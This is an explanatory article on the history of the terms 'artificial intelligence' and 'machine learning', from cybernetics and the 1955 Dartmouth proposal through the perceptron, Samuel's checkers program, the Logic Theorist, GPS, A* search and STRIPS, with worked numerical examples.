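# "Artificial intelligence" and "machine learning": how the meaning of AI moved from symbolic search and planning to statistical learning

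## What "AI" and "machine learning" refer to

"Artificial intelligence" (AI) refers to the goal of building machines that do what takes intelligence in people. It also refers to the research field that grew up around that goal, and companies use it as a label for products. Machine learning is a family of methods by which a program improves at a task through data or experience, without a person writing each rule. Both terms date from the 1950s. From the 1960s to the 1980s, "AI" mostly meant programs that searched and reasoned with explicit symbols, such as logical statements and rules that people can read. Today it mostly means systems trained on data, especially the large language models behind chatbots, which learn by predicting text. Many people now use the two terms interchangeably. People disagree about whether this is right, partly because they use "AI" in different senses without saying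 so.

### Goal, field and label

The computer scientist John McCarthy (2007), in *What is Artificial Intelligence?*, defined AI as the science and engineering of making intelligent machines. He said its ultimate aim was to make programs that solve problems and achieve goals in the world as well as humans do, but that many people in particular research areas are much less ambitious. People can therefore work in AI without pursuing that aim.

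The term "AI" is also used more loosely. In *Challenges for an Ontology of Artificial Intelligence*, the physicist Scott Hawley (2019) writes that some researchers use it as a marketing term, some of them reluctantly, because it excites the public more than "machine learning", which in turn excites them more than "statistics". Luccioni and LaCroix (2026) add in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?* that the term is evaluative as well as descriptive, because it gives a system prestige and suggests autonomy or authority regardless of what the system does.

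The label "AI" also drifted from the research in the 1980s, when companies sold expert systems, programs that apply rules drawn from human specialists. Business buyers wanted to know where in the product the AI was. The AI researcher Roger Schank (1991) wrote in *Where's the AI?* that it lay in the researchers' skill at finding out what the experts knew and representing it well. Because that answer would not impress venture capitalists, sellers pointed instead to the "inference engine", the part of the program that applied the rules, and buyers came to expect one in any AI product.

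The philosophers Erler and Müller (2025), in *AI as IA*, divide the meaning of "AI" differently, into a research programme and the set of methods it uses. Their list of methods includes machine learning, search, expert systems and control engineering, and they note that many of these are also used outside AI research. Whether a method is called AI can therefore depend on where it is used.

Some statements about AI appear to contradict each other only because they use the term in different senses. In *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025) observe that people now equate AI almost exclusively with machine learning, but shortly afterwards they divide AI into knowledge-based approaches, machine learning and hybrids of the two. Both statements can be right, because the first describes how people use the term and the second describes what the field contains. Luccioni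 and LaCroix go further, concluding from the same loose usage that "AI" refers to no coherent class of things. Their examples do show writers shifting from methods to products to imagined future machines, which is a good reason to specify the intended sense, but they don't show that every sense is unusable.

### Four ways of defining AI

Pei Wang argues in *On Defining Artificial Intelligence* (2019) that a good working definition should stay close to common usage, draw a sharp boundary, lead to fruitful research and be as simple as possible. These requirements conflict, which may be why researchers have kept producing definitions for seventy years. Most define AI by its aim, its behaviour, its method, or who does the work.

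The oldest definitions of AI describe its aim. The earliest entry in Rapaport's catalogue, *Some Definitions of "Artificial Intelligence"* (2022), is the 1955 proposal for a summer workshop at Dartmouth College, which was based on the conjecture that a machine could in principle simulate every feature of intelligence. In 1971, Nils Nilsson described the aim more plainly as building machines that perform tasks which normally require human intelligence. These definitions are close to common usage, but they leave the boundary of AI unclear because, as McCarthy conceded, there was still no solid definition of intelligence that did not depend on the human case. *Defining AI (Annotated)* (2021), from AI100, a long-running Stanford study of the field, adopts a later definition of Nilsson's, in which intelligence is whatever lets a thing function "appropriately and with foresight in its environment".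 The panel therefore placed pocket calculators and thermostats on the same spectrum as the human brain.

Behavioural definitions of AI depend only on what the machine does. James Slagle, also in 1971, wrote that AI researchers try to get machines to exhibit behaviour that people call intelligent in humans. Alan Turing's test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in typed conversation, is also based only on behaviour. McCarthy thought that passing should count as proof of intelligence and that failing should not count against it. He also remarked that a rather dumb program can fool some people.

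Schank's example of SHRDLU shows a deeper problem with judging AI by behaviour. SHRDLU, Terry Winograd's celebrated 1972 program, worked on 31 example sentences. Anyone could write a program in a day that matched those 31 sentences with 31 responses and behaved identically on them. People considered Winograd's program AI because they believed it got its answers in the right way and would scale up to more sentences.

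A popular variant defines AI as getting a computer to do what people thought only humans could do. This has the odd result that a task stops counting as AI once a computer can do it, which AI100 calls the "AI effect". Schank gave the examples of optical character readers and chess programs, which had been AI years earlier but which most people would have said were not AI by 1991.

Definitions by method identify AI by its techniques. Sigillito, in *Artificial Intelligence Research at APL*, suggested that a list of areas might be better than a definition: representing knowledge, reasoning with it, learning, language, vision, expert systems and so on. In *The Nature of AI*, the Edinburgh researcher Alan Bundy (1983) tried to state what the items on such a list have in common. He argued that most AI researchers spend most of their time investigating computational techniques that have the potential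 for exhibiting intelligent behaviour. A list of techniques gives the sharpest boundary of the four kinds of definition, but it dates quickly as people invent new techniques.

Stone, Brooks and Brynjolfsson (2021) write in *An Operational Definition (Annotated)* that "AI can also be defined by what AI researchers do". This definition is circular, but it describes how people often drew the field's boundary in practice. When Schank arrived at Yale in 1974, colleagues told him that a junior member of the faculty was in AI. The man had written a program that recognised the spoken numbers one to ten. Schank supposed that it compared each sound with ten stored patterns, judged that this method would never extend to a whole vocabulary, and concluded that the man was not an AI person "in any sense of the word". Telling the story in 1991, he admitted that one could by then conceive of a program that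 stored every English word and compared sounds with them in the same way.

### One loan decision, made two ways

Machine learning has a more settled definition than AI. Under the usual one, from Tom Mitchell's textbook *Machine Learning* (1997), a program learns if experience E improves its performance on a class of tasks T, as measured by P. In an example from Seoul National University's *Machine Learning* course notes, T is playing checkers, P is the percentage of games won, and E is playing practice games against itself. The definition does not require intelligence, neural networks or statistics, so a program that worked out readable logical rules from examples would qualify.

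An invented example shows how machine learning differs from hand-written rules. A lender wants to predict whether an applicant will repay a loan, and knows how many payments each applicant has missed in the past two years and what share of their monthly income the instalments would take.

A loan officer could write a program with two rules: refuse anyone who has missed a payment, and refuse anyone whose instalments would take more than 30% of their income. Everyone else gets the loan. The officer has decided which facts matter, where the limits lie and how to combine them, and the data only describe the person applying. The officer may have learned those limits from years of bad loans, but the program does not change, however many applications it processes.

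The other way is to choose a formula and leave its numbers blank:

score = a + b × (missed payments) + c × (instalments, in tenths of income)

The lender then looks up six past borrowers, writes 1 for each who repaid and 0 for each who did not, and has a computer find the values of a, b and c that bring the scores as close as possible to those ones and zeros. The standard way to do this is to minimize the sum of the squared differences, a technique called least squares that statisticians have used for two centuries. For these six borrowers it gives a = 1.5, b = −0.5 and c = −1/6. The lender makes a loan when the score is above 0.5, halfway between the two outcomes.

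| Missed payments | Instalments as share of income | Outcome | Two rules | Fitted score | Decision by score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | repaid | lend | 1.17 | lend |
| 0 | 40% | repaid | refuse | 0.83 | lend |
| 1 | 10% | repaid | refuse | 0.83 | lend |
| 1 | 50% | not repaid | refuse | 0.17 | refuse |
| 2 | 20% | not repaid | refuse | 0.17 | refuse |
| 2 | 40% | not repaid | refuse | −0.17 | refuse |

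The score sorts all six cases correctly, while the officer's rules sort four. But the computer chose the weights to fit these cases, so a fair test would use new applicants. Under those weights, one missed payment counts exactly as much as 30 percentage points of income, which no person decided. A new applicant with one missed payment and instalments at 20% of income scores 0.67 and gets the loan, whereas the officer would have refused it under the rules.

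Suppose the third borrower in the table had failed to repay. Refitting then gives a = 0.83, b = −0.5 and c = 0, and the same new applicant scores 0.33 and is refused. The formula changed because one past outcome changed, without anyone rewriting a rule. The new formula also leaves out the share of income, which no sensible loan officer would accept. Six cases are too few to fit a reliable formula.

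In the fitted version, people still supplied the two facts, the shape of the formula, the past cases, the meaning of "repaid", the measure of closeness and the cut-off. Three numbers came from the data. In Mitchell's terms, T is predicting repayment, P is the share of new applicants predicted correctly, and E is the record of past loans. Either approach works with two facts per applicant, but a photograph has millions of pixels, and nobody can write down which combinations of them make a face. The computer scientist Pedro Domingos argues that generalising from examples is often feasible and cost-effective where manual programming is not.

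Which of the two programs counts as AI has depended on the decade. McCarthy listed advising whether to accept a credit card purchase, which is similar to the loan decision, among the most feasible kinds of expert system, so hand-written rules for such a decision would count as AI. Hawley reports that many people did not formerly regard fitting a curve to data as AI, and he wonders whether people who have seen machines learn now dismiss expert systems as "just" nested if-then statements.

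### Machine learning as a subset of AI

The textbook picture shows the terms as nested circles. AI contains machine learning, which contains deep learning, the use of neural networks with many layers. All machine learning is therefore AI, but AI also includes search, planning and expert systems, which fall outside machine learning. Hawley groups IBM's chess program Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, with systems built on human-programmed expertise, whereas AlphaZero mastered chess by playing against itself. In the textbook picture, both programs are AI, but only AlphaZero is machine learning.

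The picture of machine learning as a circle inside AI matches how people in the field now talk well enough. McCarthy's own list of the branches of AI includes "learning from experience" alongside search and planning. But read strictly, the picture also makes the six-borrower formula AI, along with every straight line that a scientist ever fitted to measurements. Hawley, who trained as a computational astrophysicist, wrote equation-solving programs for years that improved their answers step by step, and he never thought of them as learning. He suspects that whether people call a system AI may depend more on its intended use than on its algorithm. If so, a system that uses machine learning is not necessarily AI.

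Much of machine learning developed outside AI, so its history also doesn't fit the diagram that draws it as a circle inside AI. Hawley traces it mainly to cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. That is probably too strong, since one of the first learning programs played checkers, a standard AI problem. Still, the lecture slides for Mitchell's 1997 textbook list AI as only one of eight disciplines that bear on machine learning, alongside others such as statistics, control theory, information theory and psychology. In *Machine Learning and Statistics*, a talk on the connection between the two fields, Williams (2006) quoted a definition that ties machine learning to tasks associated with AI. Erler and Müller add that when "AI" acquired a bad reputation, between about 1975 and 1995, parts of the research programme continued under their own names, such as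 pattern recognition and data mining.

Much early AI did no learning. Schank wrote in *The Current State Of AI* (1983) that almost none of the programs written in his own laboratory at Yale changed with experience. For example, he said, a program that understood stories could read the same one three times without getting bored or even noticing the repetition. He proposed that a program that does not learn is not an AI program, and admitted that this would exclude most people working in the field. Bundy replied that anyone who clarifies a vague term must pay some attention to how most people use it, and asked what everyone should call the work Schank had ruled out.

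Bundy was surely right about how the term was used in 1983. But Schank's proposal reverses the textbook diagram, which places machine learning inside AI. If every AI program must learn, then AI is a subset of machine learning, and the planners and expert systems in the outer circle no longer count as AI. The diagram can't be used to settle the disagreement because it assumes the outer boundary that Bundy and Schank disputed. That boundary has also moved. *Artificially intelligent agents in the social and behavioral sciences* (2025), a history of AI programs in those fields, notes that the connotations of "AI" have fluctuated with the dominant paradigm.

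## Learning machines and the naming of artificial intelligence, 1943 to 1959

Most AI programs of Schank's day did not learn, but the people who chose the name "artificial intelligence" in 1955 had put learning first among the features of intelligence they hoped to reproduce. By then other researchers had spent more than a decade working on machines that adapt to their surroundings, mostly under the name cybernetics.

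### Model neurons and giant brains

In 1943 the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch and the logician Walter Pitts published a mathematical model of a nerve cell. *Neurons Spike Back* (Cardon, Cointet and Mazières, 2018) describes a model neuron that multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results, and fires if the sum exceeds a threshold. Suppose a neuron has two inputs, each 0 or 1, and both weights are 1. With a threshold of 1.5 it fires only when both inputs are 1, so it computes the logical "and". With a threshold of 0.5 it computes "or". A negative weight gives "not", and a network of such neurons can compute any formula of elementary logic.

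This neuron did not learn, because somebody had to choose its weights. In 1949 the neuropsychologist Donald Hebb suggested how weights might change by themselves. He proposed that when one neuron repeatedly activates another, the connection between them gets stronger.

Cybernetics took its name from a 1948 book by the mathematician Norbert Wiener. Its main principle was negative feedback, in which a machine measures the gap between what it did and what it should have done, and uses it to correct itself. Wiener's device for aiming anti-aircraft fire predicted where a plane would go, compared the prediction with the plane's actual path, and kept adjusting. Cardon and colleagues stress that such a machine needs no plans, reasoning or internal picture of the world. They concede that the cybernetic machines of the 1950s were laboratory devices that could do very little.

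Meanwhile, people were calling ordinary computers brains. In *Conjoined Twins*, a column in Communications of the ACM, the historian Thomas Haigh traces this to the design of the computer itself. In his 1945 description of the EDVAC, which set out the architecture of modern computers, John von Neumann called the logic circuits "neurons", the larger components "organs" and the storage unit "memory". Only "memory" still sounds normal. Edmund Berkeley went further in his popular book *Giant Brains* (1949), where he defined a mechanical brain as anything that handled information, moved it between its parts, and could flexibly control the order of its operations. Readers could build one at home from two light bulbs, some relays and two paper tape readers.

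A computer that prints payslips is thinking by Berkeley's standard. Haigh therefore describes the founding of AI as a retreat. The founders counted as thought only certain activities that were hard to program, such as learning, forming concepts and using language. Difficulty was thus part of the idea of AI from the start, which helps to explain why tasks drop out of AI once computers can do them.

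Alan Turing's 1950 paper *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* is best known for its conversation test. Near the end, Turing recommended that researchers start by trying two approaches. One was to program a machine for an abstract activity such as chess. The other was to give a machine good sense organs and teach it to understand and speak English, much as people teach a child. Turing thought it might be easier to program a simulation of a child's mind and then educate it, partly through rewards and punishments, than to program an adult mind directly.

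The founders of AI do not seem to have got the choice between Turing's two routes from him, though the field's later history can be read as a contest between them. Years afterwards, McCarthy asked a panel of AI pioneers whether any of them had read Turing's paper early in their work, and none had. He recalled this in a 1988 review of *The Question of Artificial Intelligence*, a collection edited by Brian Bloomfield, where he also wrote that the paper became well known only after a 1956 anthology reprinted it.

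### The Dartmouth proposal

In August 1955, four researchers asked the Rockefeller Foundation to fund a two-month, ten-person summer study of "artificial intelligence" at Dartmouth College. *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, 1955) based the study on the conjecture that a machine could simulate "every aspect of learning or any other feature of intelligence". The researchers wanted machines to use language, form concepts, solve problems that only people could then solve, and improve themselves.

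The first topic, automatic computers, is about programming. The proposers thought that existing machines might be too slow and have too little memory, but that the bigger obstacle was that nobody knew how to write programs that made full use of them. On the topic of language, they speculated that much of human thought consists of manipulating words according to rules. On this view, forming a generalization means adding a new word, along with rules about which sentences containing it follow from which others. They admitted that nobody had formulated this idea precisely or worked out any examples.

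The next topic is "neuron nets", or how to arrange a set of hypothetical neurons so that they form concepts. McCarthy and colleagues named several people who had worked on this, including McCulloch, Pitts and two of the proposers, and judged that the partial results so far needed more theory. The topic after that, the size of a calculation, starts from the observation that one can solve any well-defined problem by trying every possible answer in turn. Since this usually takes far too long, the proposers wanted a way to measure how efficient a calculation is. This topic is the closest the list comes to search, which dominated the next two decades of AI.

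The Dartmouth proposal has only three sentences on self-improvement. The proposers expected a truly intelligent machine to improve itself, and noted that people had already suggested some schemes for this. They also proposed to describe how a machine could form abstractions "from sensory and other data", which is close to what people now ask of machine learning. The last item on their list, randomness and creativity, suggests that creative thinking differs from merely competent thinking by including some randomness guided by intuition. Lindquist (2026) argues in *Weird A.I.* that the builders of early neural networks, too, deliberately made room for intuition and emotion, although standard histories present computing as a project of calculation and control.

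Three of the four proposers also mentioned learning or nerve nets in their descriptions of themselves. Marvin Minsky had built a machine that simulated learning by nerve nets and had written his doctoral thesis on neural networks. Nathaniel Rochester of IBM had simulated nerve nets on computers to test theories in neurophysiology. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, listed the design of machines that learn among his interests. McCarthy mentioned neither topic, although he had worked on how a model of the brain relates to its environment.

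McCarthy recalled in *The Dartmouth Conference* (1987) that the foundation gave the study $7,500, half of what the organizers had requested, and that most participants came for short periods that did not all overlap. They did no real joint work, and only two groups had results from actual programs. Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and Cliff Shaw reported on the Logic Theorist, which proved theorems in logic, and Arthur Samuel of IBM reported on a checkers program that learned. The working programs presented under the new name thus included both symbolic reasoning and learning.

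### Why McCarthy chose the name

McCarthy traced his choice of name to his disappointment with *Automata Studies*, a volume for which he and Shannon had been collecting papers. Shannon wanted a modest title and ruled out any phrase that suggested machine intelligence. McCarthy found many of the papers they received pedestrian, so when it was his turn to name something, he wanted "to nail the flag to the mast". He vaguely remembered having seen or heard "artificial intelligence" before, but nobody had found where. The Oxford English Dictionary's earliest example is the proposal itself, according to Language Log's *The history of "artificial intelligence"*.

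In the review of Bloomfield's book, McCarthy said he had also wanted to escape association with cybernetics. He thought its concentration on "analog feedback" was misguided, and he wanted to avoid having to either accept Wiener as a guru or argue with him. Both accounts date from more than thirty years after the event, and McCarthy warned that the 1987 one was based only on memory. The accounts are compatible, since a bolder name could both attract people with bolder aims and distance the field from Wiener.

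A history quoted in *The Relentlessness and Multiple Lives of AI* describes considerable disagreement at Dartmouth over the name "artificial intelligence", with "cybernetics" and "automata studies" among the alternatives. Newell and Simon kept calling their work "complex information processing" for some years. McCarthy remarked that the organizations that resisted the term "AI" longest did not contribute much to the subject. The remark is odd because he had just mentioned Newell and Simon, who had brought a working program to Dartmouth when he and Minsky, by his own account, had only theories.

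Cardon and colleagues write that McCarthy and Minsky coined the term "artificial intelligence" to oppose the connectionism of early cybernetics, which tried to build intelligence out of neural networks. If they are right, the term was meant to exclude the neural networks that now make up most of the field.

The evidence for this is weaker than the story suggests. Cardon and colleagues say that nobody is more explicit than McCarthy about the break with cybernetics. They quote his remark about Wiener as an objection to the "focus on feedback", but the original has "analog feedback". Analog machines work with continuous quantities such as voltages, whereas McCarthy had come to believe that the way forward was to program digital computers. His objection therefore doesn't apply to neural networks, which a digital computer can simulate, as Rochester had already shown. People who wanted to exclude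 neural networks also wouldn't have made them one of seven topics in the founding proposal, or recruited two co-authors who worked on them. Minsky told McCarthy that McCulloch and Pitts had influenced him, but that Wiener and von Neumann had not.

Cardon and colleagues' account of what happened next is better supported. McCarthy wrote that the approaches he, Minsky, Newell and Simon developed were quite different from those of Wiener, von Neumann and McCulloch. Haigh describes how the leaders of AI drew firm boundaries that excluded some of the topics they had inherited from cybernetics, but he dates this to the 1960s. Cardon and colleagues also note that at the beginning of that decade people still regarded neural networks as a possible path for AI. The name was probably chosen in opposition to cybernetics, and above all to Wiener, and probably covered neural networks until the field's leaders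 narrowed its meaning. The machine learning researcher Michael Jordan, quoted in *On AI vs/as cybernetics*, finds it ironic that Wiener's programme, with its ties to statistics and control theory, now dominates "under the banner of McCarthy's terminology".

### The perceptron

The best-known learning machine of the period came from outside the Dartmouth group. Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at Cornell University, developed the perceptron between 1957 and 1961 with money from the US Navy. He started from McCulloch and Pitts's neuron and added a method for adjusting its weights automatically. He first tried the idea in software, then built the Mark I, an image-recognition machine with 400 photoelectric cells. Its weights were the settings of potentiometers, adjustable resistors like volume knobs, which electric motors turned during training.

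Rosenblatt experimented with several training procedures. In the one that textbooks now call the perceptron rule, the machine adds up the weights of all the inputs that are on and answers 1 if the sum is above zero, otherwise 0. A teacher supplies the correct answer. Each weight then changes as follows:

new weight = old weight + (correct answer − machine's answer) × input

If the machine answered correctly, the bracket is zero and no weights change. If it answered 0 and should have answered 1, the weight of every input that was on increases by 1. If it answered 1 and should have answered 0, the weight of every input that was on decreases by 1. Inputs that were off keep their weights.

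A hypothetical machine has nine photocells in a three-by-three grid, numbered left to right and top to bottom. It should answer 1 for the letter T and 0 for L or I. The T lights cells 1, 2, 3, 5 and 8, the L lights 1, 4, 7, 8 and 9, and the I lights 2, 5 and 8. All the weights start at zero.

| Step | Letter shown | Sum | Machine's answer | Correct answer | Change to each lit cell |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
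| 1 | T | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| 2 | L | 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| 3 | I | 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| 4 | T | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| 5 | L | −2 | 0 | 0 | none |
| 6 | I | 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| 7 | T | 2 | 1 | 1 | none |
| 8 | L | −3 | 0 | 0 | none |
| 9 | I | −1 | 0 | 0 | none |

The machine gets its first four answers wrong. The correction on the I at step 3 spoils what it had learned about the T, because the two letters share three cells. After five corrections it gets all three letters right. The weights are then 1, 0, 2 in the top row, −1, 0, 0 in the middle row and −1, −1, −1 in the bottom row. Without anyone writing the rule, the machine now counts light at the ends of the top bar in favour of a T and light along the bottom against it.

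The machine still recognises the T if its left tip is missing, when the sum is 1, but not if its right tip is missing, when the sum is 0. The right tip has a higher weight because only the T lights that cell. The L also lights the top left cell, so the correction at step 2 lowered that cell's weight.

The least-squares formula in the loan example used all the past cases at once. The perceptron takes one case at a time and adjusts its weights only when it makes a mistake. Mathematicians soon proved that if any set of weights gets every training case right, this procedure will find one after a finite number of corrections. For some simple tasks no such weights exist, and this limitation later became the main argument against single-layer perceptrons.

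The example leaves out the layer of units between the photocells and the output in Rosenblatt's machine. It also presents the perceptron as more of an engineering device than Rosenblatt did. His 1958 paper, published in a psychology journal, described it as a model of how the brain stores and organizes information.

### Samuel's checkers program

Samuel knew about Rosenblatt's work and chose a different method. His *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*, published in July 1959, distinguished two approaches to making machines learn. The "Neural-Net Approach" starts with a randomly connected network and trains it by reward and punishment. It might one day produce general-purpose learning machines, but the networks of the time were tiny. Samuel considered them simpler than the nervous system of a flatworm, to which McCulloch had compared the digital computer. The other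 approach was to design a highly organized system that could learn only certain things. It required new programming for each application, but it was already feasible and, Samuel thought, much more efficient.

Samuel chose checkers because its rules are simple but nobody can calculate every possible sequence of moves. He estimated that doing so would involve about 10^40 choices of move, which would take 10^21 centuries even at three choices per nanosecond.

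The program therefore looked ahead, usually at least three moves, and further if pieces were about to be captured. It listed its possible moves, the opponent's possible replies, its own replies to those, and so on. It then estimated how good each final position was, gave it a score, and worked backwards, assuming that it would always choose the highest score and its opponent the lowest, a procedure called minimax. If one move leads to a score of 8 or −3, depending on the reply, and another leads to 2 or 1, the program picks the second move, because a sensible opponent would answer the first with the reply that leads to −3.

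The score was a weighted sum, as in the loan formula. Its most important term was the advantage in pieces, with a king worth one and a half ordinary men. In the main experiments Samuel added 16 terms from a list of 38, such as how many squares a side could move to and how well it controlled the centre. The program had to learn which terms mattered, how much, and whether each should raise or lower the score.

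Samuel first tried a simpler kind of learning, which he called rote learning. The program stored positions from its games together with their scores. When a later three-move look-ahead ended in a stored position, that position's score already reflected three further moves, so the program was in effect looking six moves ahead. To imitate human forgetting, the program eventually deleted stored positions that it did not use. With about 53,000 positions on tape, it played very good openings and recognised most won and lost endings, but its middle game hardly improved. Samuel rated it a better-than-average novice.

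To improve the weights, Samuel had to solve what he called a logical difficulty. The program had to detect errors in its score, but the score was the only measure it had. His solution was to record the score of a position and compare it with the score the program got by looking ahead on its next turn. If the first score was 4 and the second was 10, the first had been too low, and the terms that had counted in the position's favour probably needed more weight. If the second score was lower, they needed less. The program kept a running record of how often each term had pointed in the right direction, and set the weights from that record.

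Left to itself, this method could settle on a useless score. A score that counted the squares on the board, for example, would never be contradicted by later moves. Samuel prevented this by fixing the piece-advantage term by hand. He noted that if he had given the term the wrong sign, the program would have learned to play better and better "give-away" checkers, in which the aim is to lose.

For practice, the program played against itself as two players, Alpha and Beta. Alpha changed its weights after every move, while Beta kept the same ones for a whole game. When Alpha won, Beta adopted Alpha's scoring system. After Alpha had lost several games, usually three, the program set Alpha's largest weight to zero to try to get it out of a dead end. The program also replaced terms that contributed little, moving them to the bottom of a reserve list.

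In the first 28 games Alpha won 16 and lost 12, and its learning was erratic. Fairly good amateurs who played it partway through called it "tricky but beatable". Samuel found several causes for the erratic learning. For instance, bad play by an opponent led the program to rate its own earlier position too highly. After he revised the procedure, Alpha won 18 of the next 28 games, lost 4 and drew 6, though Samuel cautioned that the two series were not strictly comparable. It played the middle game well but the opening weakly, and it still could not win an ending with two kings against one in a double corner.

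Samuel's main claim in the paper is that a computer can learn to play better checkers than the person who programmed it after eight or ten hours of playing time. According to the University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy*, after the program's famous win over a player named Robert Nealey, people got the false impression that checkers was "solved", and researchers largely ignored the game for over 25 years. Samuel himself, in his 1967 follow-up paper, *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II*, described the program as much improved but "still unable to outplay checker masters".

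Samuel called his work on the checkers program machine learning, while McCarthy called it AI and cited it as the most prominent AI research that IBM tolerated in the 1950s. Both descriptions were reasonable, since the program chose its moves by search and learned the scores that guided the search.

### A definition Samuel did not write

Samuel's 1959 paper does not contain the definition of machine learning that textbooks and websites often credit to it, the study of how to make computers learn "without being explicitly programmed". An annotated online reprint includes the definition in its notes, beside Samuel's text. *Arthur Lee Samuel*, an online biography, calls the paper the first printed source for the term "machine learning" and the definition a universally cited paraphrase. In a 2004 tutorial, the computer scientist John Koza used a similar wording, phrased as a question, and more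 cautiously wrote "Attributed to Arthur Samuel (1959)".

Samuel's own wording is closer to the behavioural definitions of AI. He wrote of programming a computer to behave in a way that would be described as involving learning if people or animals did it. He also hoped that learning from experience would eventually remove the need for "much of this detailed programming effort". The familiar definition presents that hope as already achieved. His program depended on a great deal of explicit programming, since he supplied the rules of checkers, the look-ahead, the 38 candidate terms and the value of a king.

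Samuel described learning more exactly in a 1962 essay, quoted in *Arthur Samuel and the 'Frontier of Automation'* (2021). He wrote that a machine would "learn" from its experience if it had an automatic way of testing how well its current weights perform and a mechanism for altering them to improve that performance. This description fits Rosenblatt's perceptron as well as Samuel's own program, even though he had put the two in separate categories in 1959.

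## AI as search and planning, 1956 to 1975

In the two decades after the Dartmouth meeting, the best-known AI groups concentrated on search. Their programs worked on explicit symbols and explored sequences of steps until they found one that reached a goal. Samuel's checkers program searched for good moves and also learned from its games.

### The Logic Theorist and the General Problem Solver

In early 1956 Herbert Simon told his students, "Over Christmas, Al Newell and I invented a thinking machine." He meant the Logic Theorist, the theorem prover they took to Dartmouth that summer. When Simon spoke, they had only simulated it on paper. Cliff Shaw later got it to run on a computer at RAND, a research organisation in California.

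A proof in logic starts from axioms, which are statements accepted without proof, and applies fixed rules to derive new statements. In principle, a computer can find a proof by applying every rule to every axiom, then to every result, and so on. But if each step offers ten options, there are a million possible sequences of six steps. Haigh explains in his Communications of the ACM column that the Logic Theorist treated reasoning as a tree whose branches were sequences of possible operations. It used heuristics, or rules of thumb, to cut off branches that looked unpromising.

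The program worked mostly backwards, from the theorem to the axioms. Suppose it has to prove "if p implies not-p, then not-p". It looks for an axiom that it can turn into this statement by substitution. One axiom is "if p or p, then p", and replacing p with not-p gives "if not-p or not-p, then not-p". In this logic "p implies q" is defined as "not-p or q", so "not-p or not-p" is another way of writing "p implies not-p", and the proof is complete. When no axiom fitted, the program looked for a known statement of the form "if X, then the theorem" and tried to prove X instead, which started a new branch of the search. One heuristic was to skip axioms whose structure differed too much from the target's. This saved time, but the program could skip the axiom it needed.

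The team tested the program on *Principia Mathematica*, in which Bertrand Russell and Alfred North Whitehead had tried to derive mathematics from logic. It proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in the second chapter, according to *The Logic Theorist and its children*, and one of its proofs was more elegant than the original. History of Information's *Newell, Simon & Shaw Develop the First Artificial Intelligence Program* identifies it as the proof of theorem 2.85. The Journal of Symbolic Logic would not publish a short article that listed the Logic Theorist as a co-author. The theorems were elementary and already had proofs, but the team was not looking for new mathematics. *Empirical explorations of the logic theory machine* (1957) presents the program as a case study in heuristics, built to find out how it is possible to solve difficult problems.

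The team's next program, the General Problem Solver (GPS), was an attempt to separate the method of solving problems from knowledge of any particular subject. Newell and Simon recalled in their Turing Award lecture, *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry* (1976), that many of its basic ideas came from records of people thinking aloud as they worked on problems. In the program's method, called means-ends analysis, it compares the present situation with the goal, picks out a difference, and chooses an action that reduces differences of that kind. If the action is not yet possible, making it possible becomes a new goal, and the program applies the same method to that goal.

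For example, someone wants to hang a picture that is on the floor. A nail would hold it up, but driving in the nail takes a hammer, and the hammer is in the shed. The person can walk to the shed right away, so the last step they think of is the first one they take.

Means-ends analysis applies to many subjects, but for each one somebody has to list the possible actions and the differences each action reduces. Haigh writes that Newell and Simon's techniques worked startlingly well on textbook logic theorems but were disappointing when researchers used GPS to extend them to other situations.

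### A* search

GPS could not guarantee that it would find the best solution, or any solution. In *A Formal Basis for the Heuristic Determination of Minimum Cost Paths*, Hart, Nilsson and Raphael (1968) of the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) described a method that could. They contrasted two existing approaches to finding paths. Mathematicians had methods that always found the cheapest path, but they paid less attention to how much computing this took. Other researchers, including Samuel, used special knowledge of a problem to save effort, but generally could not promise the cheapest path. The new method, A* (pronounced "A star"), combines the two approaches by means of a formula:

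f(n) = g(n) + h(n)

Here n is a place on a map, or more generally any situation that can arise while solving a problem. The length of the shortest route found so far from the start to n is g(n), and h(n) is an estimate of the remaining distance to the goal. Their sum, f(n), estimates the length of the whole route through n. The program repeatedly picks the place with the lowest f and looks at the roads leading out of it, stopping when the place it picks is the goal. On a road map, h can be the straight-line distance to the goal.

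An invented map has five towns. Roads lead from Start to South (65 miles), North (85 miles) and West (35 miles). Roads to Goal run 90 miles from South, 55 from North and 150 from West. In a straight line, Goal is 60 miles from South, 50 from North and 130 from West.

| Step | Town picked | Towns waiting afterwards, with g + h = f |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Start | South 65 + 60 = 125; North 85 + 50 = 135; West 35 + 130 = 165 |
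| 2 | South | North 85 + 50 = 135; Goal 155 + 0 = 155; West 35 + 130 = 165 |
| 3 | North | Goal 140 + 0 = 140; West 35 + 130 = 165 |
| 4 | Goal | The program stops, with a route of 140 miles through North |

At step 2 the program has already found a complete route, 155 miles through South. It keeps searching because a route through North might be as short as 135 miles. The route through North turns out to be 140 miles. No route through West can be shorter than 165 miles, so the program never examines the road from West to Goal.

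The result depends on h never being too high. If the estimate for North were 80 miles instead of 50, its f would be 165, and the program would return the 155-mile route through South. Hart and colleagues proved that A* always finds the cheapest path if h never exceeds the true remaining cost. They also proved that, if the estimates for different places are consistent with one another, no method with the same guarantee and no more information examines fewer places, except by luck in breaking ties. They added that one might deliberately use an h that is sometimes too high, to reduce computing at the risk of an occasional detour.

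If h is zero everywhere, it is never too high, so A* still finds the shortest route, but h no longer indicates the direction of the goal. On the five-town map, A* would pick West right after Start, because West is closest, then South and North, and only then Goal.

### STRIPS and the three blocks

A robot that moves objects around needs more than a map, because each action changes the world in which the next one takes place. In *STRIPS*, Nilsson and Fikes (1970) described a planner for such problems before they had finished programming it. STRIPS, short for Stanford Research Institute Problem Solver, represents the world as a set of logical statements. Each action has preconditions, a list of facts to delete, and a list of facts to add.

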